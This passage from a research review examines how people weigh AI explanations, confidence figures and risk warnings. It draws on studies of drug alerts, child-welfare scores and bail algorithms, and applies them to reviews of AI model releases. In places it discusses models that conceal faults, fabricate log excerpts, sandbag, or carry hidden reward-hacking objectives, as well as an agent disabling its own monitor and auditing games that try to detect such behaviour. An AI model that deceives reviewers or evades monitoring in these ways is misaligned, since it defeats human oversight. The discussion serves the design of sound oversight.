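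This is only weak evidence against Yaniv's prediction, because the two groups differed in the number of features as well as in whether they could see the formula. A formula is also a limited kind of reason, since it shows how the model adds up a price but gives no argument that the price is right.

Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting one kind of mistake. The model added $350,000 for every extra bathroom, so its prediction for a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed where the error came from.

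Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a notice that the apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and those who could see the formula no longer differed significantly from those who could not. The notice was short, and anyone could confirm it by counting the rooms. A reviewer with several hundred pages of a model's reasoning may benefit more from one line saying that the tests used an older version of the model than from the pages themselves.

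### Explanations of individual answers

People respond to arguments for a particular answer. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. If an AI is far more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it will improve their results, so an experiment can't show whether an explanation helped them judge its answers.

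Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. For logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that the researchers had adapted from a test preparation book.

On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. People who also saw highlighted words supporting the answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation in favour of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out.

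The book reviews were an exception, because people who saw the explanation did somewhat better on them when the AI was wrong. Most people working without the AI had judged those particular reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed the AI's clear mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations helped. In one version, an expert chose the highlighted text, and the AI also showed the case for the other answer when it was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of people with this version called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. A developer that asks reviewers whether a model's explanations are useful could be similarly misled.

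### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that people ignore an explanation when checking it takes as much work as doing the task. They tested this with 731 people and a series of mazes, each with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, which was correct 80% of the time, and highlighted a route to it as the explanation. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

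The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. On small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly quickly, the highlighted route made no clear difference. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. Following a route through a maze that size is much quicker than finding one.

The same information did not help in a less convenient form. Participants who received the route as a written list of steps ("left, left, up") accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

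A model's evidence about its own risks may be much harder to check than a maze. In these studies, researchers built the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A model that is mistaken about a risk, or is concealing one, could supply evidence with no flaw that a reviewer can see.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. On this view, an accurate account of how the AI reached its answer doesn't help much if people can't use it to check whether the answer is correct. The paper compares useful explanations to solutions to certain mathematical problems, which take a very long time to find but little time to check.

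To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's advice. In the 24 where it did not, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone only three times, and in those three cases they also did so without the explanation. In the five where people could verify the advice, the person and the AI together outperformed either one alone every time.

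The split is suspiciously clean. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published. One of the five successes is a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, which Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed as a case where the team did not outperform the AI. The maze studies are stronger evidence, because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and assigned people to conditions.

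Evidence for a warning will often be easier to check than evidence for a reassurance, because some answers are easier to verify than their opposites. A single legal route through a maze proves that there is a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, in a release review, one log entry can establish that an agent switched off its monitor, but no single entry can establish that a model is safe.

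Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and leave out auditing. Even if an explanation of how a system works can't confirm any particular answer, it may help an auditor predict where the system will fail next, which reviewers also need to do.

### Reasoning text from language models

Language models can write out their reasoning in prose, which is easier to read than a formula and may also be more persuasive. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Even when it does, it helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can spot errors in it.

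In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high school graduates judge an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose people who could follow the reasoning but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged whether eight answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers.

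| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were wrong. People who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and so did people who saw arguments on both sides. The two groups differed in how readily they accepted answers overall. These data don't support as sharp a contrast as Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that reasoning text is persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides really improved people's ability to tell right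 answers from wrong ones.

The experiment was also small, with about 200 judgements per group. Chance alone could produce a difference of up to 10 percentage points in accuracy between two groups, and the largest difference was under 7. Two-sided arguments still look like the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. A developer could ask a model for the best case against its own claim that the risk is low, and give the reviewer both arguments.

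Reasoning text and summaries seemed to help most when people knew the kind of problem well, while two-sided arguments seemed to help most when people doubted they could solve it. This fits the idea that some readers can check a text that merely persuades others.

The layout of the reasoning can mislead people as well. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), Lim, Shin and Hong showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, such as a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem divided into smaller ones. All the original solutions reached the right answer, but the researchers planted one error in 42 of them, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked participants to find it.

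Participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they found errors more easily in the plain series of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also reported more errors that weren't there, and they were often very trusting and reluctant to check. A tidy report with numbered sections may therefore seem easier to review than a plain list of events but make mistakes harder to find.

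People also seem to judge the reasoning by whether they agree with the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that trust depended more on agreement with the model's answer than on anything else the researchers measured. People who agreed with the answer and had more trust in the model caught fewer errors. Causation could run either way, because someone who misses an error has no reason to lose trust. But a reviewer who already expects to approve a release might read a model's argument for the release's safety less carefully than an argument for delay.

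Readers in that experiment found missing steps particularly hard to notice, perhaps because people fill in unstated steps without realising it. A model's case for release could contain only true sentences and still leave out the test that matters most.

### Confidence figures and sources

Even an accurate confidence figure can't separate true warnings from false ones with the same figure. If a model attaches 80% confidence to 100 warnings and 20 are false, the figure is accurate for the group but doesn't show which 20 to ignore. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but, for this reason, didn't make their decisions more accurate.

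People may also read more confidence into an answer than the model has. According to Palod and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Xiong and colleagues found that models are often overconfident when they state their confidence as a figure, particularly on specialised subjects. A reviewer who reads such a figure correctly and accepts it could therefore still overestimate how likely the answer is to be right.

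In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues also describe, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies in the model's explanation. Readers can check an answer against a source, and they can spot an inconsistency without any outside information. In a release review, the equivalent of a source is a link to the original test record.

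### One flag with three kinds of support

The earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 of them faulty, can show what each kind of support is worth. Flags appear for 30 of the faulty models and 95 of the sound ones. A delay costs $3 million, and releasing a faulty model costs $20 million. Suppose every flag contains the same claim, that an agent switched off its own monitor during testing.

If the flag appears alone, the reviewer gives it only 0.4 of its proper weight, estimates the risk at below the 15% limit, and releases every model, as before. If the model adds three well-written paragraphs on why an agent without a monitor is dangerous, the real risk stays at 24%, because the paragraphs are equally convincing for true and false flags. But they persuade the reviewer to give the flag its full weight, so the reviewer's estimate rises to 24% and the reviewer delays all 125 flagged models.

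In the third case, the flag comes with a log excerpt and a link to the original log, which the model can't edit. The reviewer opens the log and finds the event for 24 of the 30 faulty models. The reviewer also finds it for 19 of the 95 sound models, perhaps because an engineer had told the agent to switch the monitor off.

| Shown with the flag | Reviewer's estimate | Models delayed | Faulty models delayed | Cost of delays and harm |
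|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 | $1,000 million |
| Fluent rationale | 24% | 125 | 30 | $775 million |
| Log entry, checked | 56% if confirmed, 7% if not | 43 | 24 | $649 million |

The rationale improves the result because it happens to correct the reviewer's discounting of the flags. It would be just as persuasive if the flags carried no information. Suppose they appeared for 30% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. If the rationale persuaded the reviewer to delay every flagged model, the company would delay 300 models to find 15 faults. The total cost would be $1,600 million, far more than if the reviewer had ignored the flags.

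Checking the log helps the reviewer tell higher-risk flags from lower-risk ones. Compared with delaying every flagged model, it saves $126 million across 125 checks, so it is worthwhile if each check costs less than about $1 million. However, it misses six faulty models that the reviewer would otherwise have delayed. Even when the log doesn't confirm a flag, the risk is 7%, slightly above the 5% that the reviewer started from.

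All of this depends on the reviewer opening the original log, because the model could have shortened or made up any excerpt in its own message. The reviewer must also understand what the entry means and have the authority to delay the release. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats both as conditions for intervening in an AI system, and warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

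### Auditing games

In the example, the flag told the reviewer where to look. In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model, and teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one with a model that had a hidden objective related to reward hacking. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later set of auditing tests.

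The result shows that people can find a hidden objective in a language model, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate reliably (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%). Four teams are also too few to show which evidence they needed. Even if the one team that failed had been the only one without access to some important material, that pattern would have a one in four chance of occurring by luck.

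Another game, by Taylor and colleagues, suggests that access does matter. The hidden fault was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. *AuditBench* reports that black-box access, which only lets auditors send prompts and read replies, was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. A model that hides an ability can also hide it from an auditor who asks about it, so the auditor may need evidence from inside the model.

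Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the audit of Marks and colleagues' model many times. *AuditBench* extends the method to models with many different hidden behaviours and training histories, to compare which auditing tools work on which models. The test models must not reveal their hidden behaviours when asked directly, because a model that does is trivial to catch and researchers learn little from it about models that conceal a fault.

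Auditing games measure whether a team finds a fault, not how much weight a reviewer gives a model's warning. A team might find every planted fault while a reviewer at the same company dismisses a correct warning because it came from a model. A successful audit does let people check a warning, though. Once a team can make the hidden behaviour appear on demand, the reviewer no longer needs to decide whether to believe the model's original warning.

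Auditing may also be harder before a release than in these games, because a team that knows it is in an auditing game has good reason to keep looking, while reviewers of a real model don't know whether there is anything to find. Three out of four is also only a hit rate. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to give teams sound models too.

### Making people think before they see the advice

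A developer can also change when reviewers see a model's assessment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three procedures cognitive forcing.

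| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing, which made people answer first, wait for the AI's advice or ask for it, reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gains on those meals probably came with losses on meals where the AI was right. The three procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two.

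Palod and colleagues report a similar pattern for advice from language models. Bo and colleagues compared several procedures and found that they reduced overreliance without making people better at choosing when to rely on the model. Such procedures may therefore suit a review in which wrongly accepting a reassurance is much worse than an unnecessary delay, but they could do harm if they also made reviewers slower to accept a correct warning.

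People found the system slightly more complex with cognitive forcing, rating its complexity at 2.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64 when they saw the advice immediately. They also liked and trusted it slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more, or preferred using it, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer that chose the procedure its reviewers liked best might therefore choose one that protects them poorly against the AI's mistakes.

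Not everyone benefited equally. The full task was to find the right ingredient and pick its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the success rate from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Reviewers may be more like the first group, but long hours before a release deadline could make careful thinking less appealing to anyone.

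### Writing down one's own judgement first

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some support for recording a judgement before seeing the model's. In their third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before learning about the model, and those who could see its formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes than those who couldn't. The researchers suggest that pricing the apartments first made people more likely to notice the unusual ones. But this compares separate experiments that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that recording the estimate caused the improvement.

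They also found that a first estimate isn't always independent of the model. In a pilot, people priced one apartment, saw the model's prediction, and then moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-feature formula soon began to give first estimates closer to the model's predictions, presumably because they had learned the formula. The researchers therefore collected all the first estimates before anyone saw the model. A reviewer who has worked with a language model for months may also have absorbed its way of judging risks. If so, writing down their own judgment before reading the model's assessment would not make that judgment independent.

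Reviewers who write down an estimate may also be reluctant to change it. In the experiments on advice between people, participants usually stayed too close to their own first answer. As a precaution, reviewers could also write down what evidence would change their estimate. A reviewer who has written "I would delay if an agent had switched off its monitor" has a specific entry to look for in the log and less room to explain it away.

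Feedback on past decisions might teach reviewers when to trust a model, but these experiments didn't compare people who received feedback with people who didn't. Bansal and colleagues told all participants after each question whether they had been right, while Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only during training. Feedback on real releases is slow and incomplete, so a developer could give reviewers practice cases with planted faults, though engineers would need time to build them.

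The experiments added little time, since waiting 30 seconds on each of 13 questions takes six and a half minutes. In a release review, forming an independent opinion takes the most time, because the reviewer has to read the test results before opening the model's assessment. A reviewer who hoped to skip that reading by using the model's summary would save no time.

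## Records of algorithmic risk warnings accepted and overridden at work

Hospitals, child-welfare offices and courts have years of records on how staff responded to algorithmic risk warnings. Doctors override most drug alerts, often for good reasons. Child-welfare hotline staff in one American county overrode wrong warnings more often than right ones. Most bail judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

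These records cover real decisions by people who knew the work, which most of the experiments could not. However, the records often don't include the outcomes of those decisions. In this section, an override means that someone received an algorithm's warning or recommendation and did not follow it.

### Drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the system may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high, or that the drug interacts badly with another. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert, give a reason and continue with the order.

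*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, estimates an average override rate of 80% (95% confidence interval 73 to 87%) for drug-interaction alerts alone.

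Doctors who override a drug interaction alert may still take it into account. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). In about three out of five overrides, the doctor kept the drug but claimed to be following the advice. Choosing a reason from a list takes little effort, and it doesn't prove that the doctor then monitored the patient or adjusted the dose.

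To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to check the patients' records against criteria based on guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the pharmacists and doctors judged 63 to 100% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but 0 to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Those within the same study agreed closely, so the wide range probably reflects differences between hospitals, alert systems and criteria.

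Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overridden alerts from six intensive care units at one institution between July 2016 and April 2017. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate, according to *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* in Becker's Hospital Review. The malpractice insurer CRICO reports that inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. This suggests the reviewers could identify the alerts that mattered, but it doesn't show that obeying those alerts would have prevented the harm, since the patients and drugs may also have differed between the two groups.

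Harm from overridden alerts seems to be uncommon. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier study by Wong and colleagues that found seven adverse drug events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts. These events were more likely after mistaken overrides.

### Why the override rate is not enough

A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts is giving them the right weight if those 90% are irrelevant and the doctor accepts the other 10%. To tell whether doctors give alerts too little weight, researchers need to know what share of the alerts that deserved a response got one. They can estimate this roughly from the override rate and the share of overrides that were appropriate.

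Poly and colleagues give an override rate of 88.5% for the intensive care study, so doctors accepted about 11.5 of every 100 alerts. If 18.4% of the overrides were inappropriate, doctors wrongly overrode about 16 alerts per 100. If every accepted alert was warranted, about 28 of the 100 alerts were warranted in total, and doctors overrode 59% of those. The share is higher if some of the accepted alerts were unnecessary. Doctors can therefore override most of the alerts they should heed even when about four out of five overrides are appropriate.

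The table shows the same calculation for two other studies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys.

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Warranted alerts overridden (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
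| Several types, intensive care | 88.5% | 81.6% | 59% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% | 32% |
| Kidney risks, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 72% |

Doctors in intensive care had the highest override rate, but doctors who received the kidney alerts overrode a larger share of the warranted ones. The last two rows are less reliable than the first because their samples came largely from doctors who overrode alerts often. The calculation also leaves out dangerous orders that never triggered an alert.

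Few researchers collect the information needed to judge whether overriding a warning was right. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of 44 studies reported clinical outcomes. The effect of drug interaction alerts on patients is also unproven, according to *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024.

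### False alarms and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard alerts, even correct ones, after receiving too many, or too many that are irrelevant. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for it in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received 326,000 drug alerts and about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

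Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left little room for acceptance to fall further.

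Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand. Their results therefore show that clinicians who received more repeats accepted fewer reminders overall, but not how many correct reminders they missed. The clinicians differed in other ways, including how sick their patients were, though the researchers adjusted for this.

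Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders and found that acceptance did not fall steadily after they appeared, as it should have if fatigue came simply from seeing the same alert for months. The evidence is mixed, though, because they also cite a study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Studies of bedside monitoring give more direct evidence on whether false alarms make people miss true ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts. Several linked frequent false or unhelpful alarms to slower or weaker responses. Some staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a patient's decline, and in a few cases staff switched the alarms off.

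Doctors can override warranted alerts for reasons other than fatigue. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were responsible, doctors should override all types of alert at similar rates, and they cite an outpatient study in which the rates varied widely. According to Poly and colleagues' figures for that study, doctors overrode 60% of drug interaction alerts and 85% of alerts suggesting a drug from an approved list. Reviewers judged only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 57% of the others. The doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. Reducing the number of alerts would do little to correct that, and it might remove some correct alerts.

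The same distinction matters for AI developers. If reviewers dismiss a model's objections because most are trivial, the developer should filter out the trivial ones. But if they dismiss one kind of objection because they don't believe the fault is serious, showing them cases where that kind of fault was serious would help more than filtering.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. If the tool predicts a very high risk that the child will have to leave home, it labels the report a "mandatory" investigation. Staff then need a supervisor's approval to decide not to investigate.

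For part of the tool's first 17 months, a technical fault gave it wrong inputs, often zeros for families that did have a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required staff to investigate. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off. The fault provided a rare natural experiment, because showing staff wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical.

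Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory. When the label was wrong, they still investigated 57%. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled reports, so the gap in investigation rates between them and the correctly labelled ones was larger than 9 percentage points.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they clearly distinguished only at the top of the scale. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers' findings on their visits supported these choices. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores in this range had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

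The likely explanation is that staff had other information. They heard the call and could open the county's database, which still showed a family's correct history. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which of these mattered most, and they wonder whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

Staff may never have realised that a score was wrong. Someone who forms an independent opinion from the file will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even without looking for errors. The tool also did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had displayed its inputs, staff might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. A reviewer who receives a model's summary of its own test results also risks trusting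 the summary and not checking the original results.

One result is hard to reconcile with the rest. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, which suggests that the score didn't influence them. But the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. The tool may have led staff to study the records more closely in general, but the data can't confirm this.

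The errors were also easy to check, because the correct facts were one screen away. "Wrong" here means different from what the tool would have shown with correct inputs. The study doesn't show whether staff could spot a family that the tool would have misjudged even with correct inputs. That kind of error is more like a model reading all the right logs and drawing the wrong conclusion.

People with the power to override don't always use it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that a tool US immigration officers use for detention decisions stopped recommending release in 2017. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and the paper reports that supervisors more often overruled the officers' decisions to release. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label and still rejected a third of them.

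### Bail judges who departed from the algorithm

American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, and some receive an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges also saw information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and comments from court staff.

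The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. Rejecting warnings more often than reassurances might be sensible in a system meant to release most defendants.

A judge may override an algorithm because they disagree with it about who is riskiest, or because they agree but are willing to release more people. To isolate disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and compared that with the number who did so among the 80 the judge released.

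On average, the judges' choices raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

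Neither how often judges overrode the algorithm nor their years of experience predicted whether they outperformed it. Former police officers were less likely to outperform it. The judges who did better than the algorithm seemed to make good use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they put more emphasis than the other judges on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race.

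The less accurate judges also reacted more to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other defendants whom the algorithm rated as low risk. This did not detectably improve misconduct rates. Reviewers of AI systems might similarly become more suspicious of every model after an incident with one, though the incident could be real evidence about another model that shares the same training.

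Public pressure did not make the judges more accurate either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. They returned to their usual rate afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

A recommendation can also influence judges without telling them anything new about the risk. In Kentucky, only some bail cases came with an algorithmic recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

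Albright suggests that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who can say that the algorithm recommended the decision. A developer could avoid giving reviewers the same excuse by having the model provide evidence and a probability, and leaving the recommendation to people.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. Likewise, if a doctor obeys an alert and cancels a drug, nobody learns whether the patient would have reacted badly to it. Records of outcomes therefore cover mainly the warnings that people overrode.

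Judging a system only by the warnings that staff overrode can make it look less accurate than it is. Suppose a system gives 1,000 warnings and 300 are right. Staff obey 600 and override 400, and they choose well, so only 40 of the overridden warnings are right. Someone who checks only what happened after the overrides will find that one warning in ten was right, and may conclude that the system is nearly useless. But the other 260 correct warnings are among the 600 that staff obeyed, so 43% of those were right.

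In the bail data, defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. This shows that the algorithm could tell the groups apart, but not that judges were wrong to release the first group. Most of those defendants might still have deserved release, and nobody knows how the high-risk defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved.

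Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Because some judges released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to the rate for all defendants, including those whom stricter judges would have jailed. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for groups with lower risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

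The conclusion depends heavily on this step. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and allowed for every possible outcome among detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been from 0% to 98%. In a more cautious version that relied less on extending the line, the share was still at least 87%.

Allegheny County's records are incomplete in a different way, because the county learns much less about families it doesn't visit. When staff act on a high score, a social worker visits the family and records what they find.

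AI developers have one advantage over courts because they can keep testing a model they have withheld. They could run it in a sandbox and look for the fault the warning described. If they did not find it, they still would not know how millions of customers would have used the model, but they would know more than a court learns about a defendant it detained.

### What carries over to AI releases

The most useful finding for release reviews is probably Allegheny County's, that people can selectively override wrong warnings when they have the original records and know how to read them. Extra information isn't enough, since most of the bail judges had more of it than the algorithm and still did worse. A reviewer's knowledge of a model should count in favour of an override only if it is relevant to the fault in question.

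Alert fatigue applies less to a single release decision than to the daily monitoring that supplies evidence for it. A person who sees hundreds of automated flags about agents' behaviour each week is like a doctor who receives alerts when ordering drugs. If that person stops opening the flags, a later reviewer may take the low number of confirmed incidents as a sign of safety. Clinicians in New York accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit, so a long list of objections from a model could also cause milder alert fatigue within one review.

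Release decisions are much rarer than the decisions in these studies. Each bail judge handled about 610 cases on average, and a developer that made ten releases a year would need 61 years to reach that number. Suppose its reviewers overrode five warnings and no fault appeared. As many as 45% of such warnings could still be right, because at that rate all five would be false about 5% of the time. Feedback is also slow, and a fault that takes a year to appear may surface after the developer has replaced the model.

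Deployment reviewers also decide as a group and influence one another. Courts assign similar cases to different judges, which let researchers compare the judges, but a developer doesn't ask several committees to decide on the same model. Unless each reviewer records an estimate beforehand, the minutes may show that the company overrode a warning but not which reviewers believed it.

Overrides at an AI company are harder to interpret than a doctor's, because a doctor can often choose another drug with little trouble, while delaying a release could lose a developer revenue and its lead over competitors. The leadership might accept a model's warning in full, estimate the risk at 24%, and release the model anyway because it considers the delay too expensive. That choice would reflect how much risk the leadership will accept, like a bail judge's preference for releasing more defendants, rather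 than how much weight it gave the warning. A written risk estimate, separate from the decision, would let outsiders see whether the leadership discounted the warning or believed it and accepted the risk.

A developer could also copy hospitals by having outside specialists read the records behind each warning and judge whether the response was reasonable given what reviewers knew at the time. This would not require waiting for outcomes. The specialists should examine both accepted and overridden warnings, as well as a sample of cases without a warning. As in the hospital reviews, specialists who share the reviewers' assumptions would tend to approve the same mistakes.

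## Tests of how accurately models report their own faults and risks

Reviewers who give a model's self-assessment little weight make a mistake only if the assessment is informative. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that whether it is informative depends on what the model is describing. Models' confidence figures separate their right answers from their wrong ones somewhat better than chance. A model that OpenAI trained to admit faults in its finished work usually did so, but models' forecasts of their own behaviour contain very little information specific to the model making them.

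### Stated confidence

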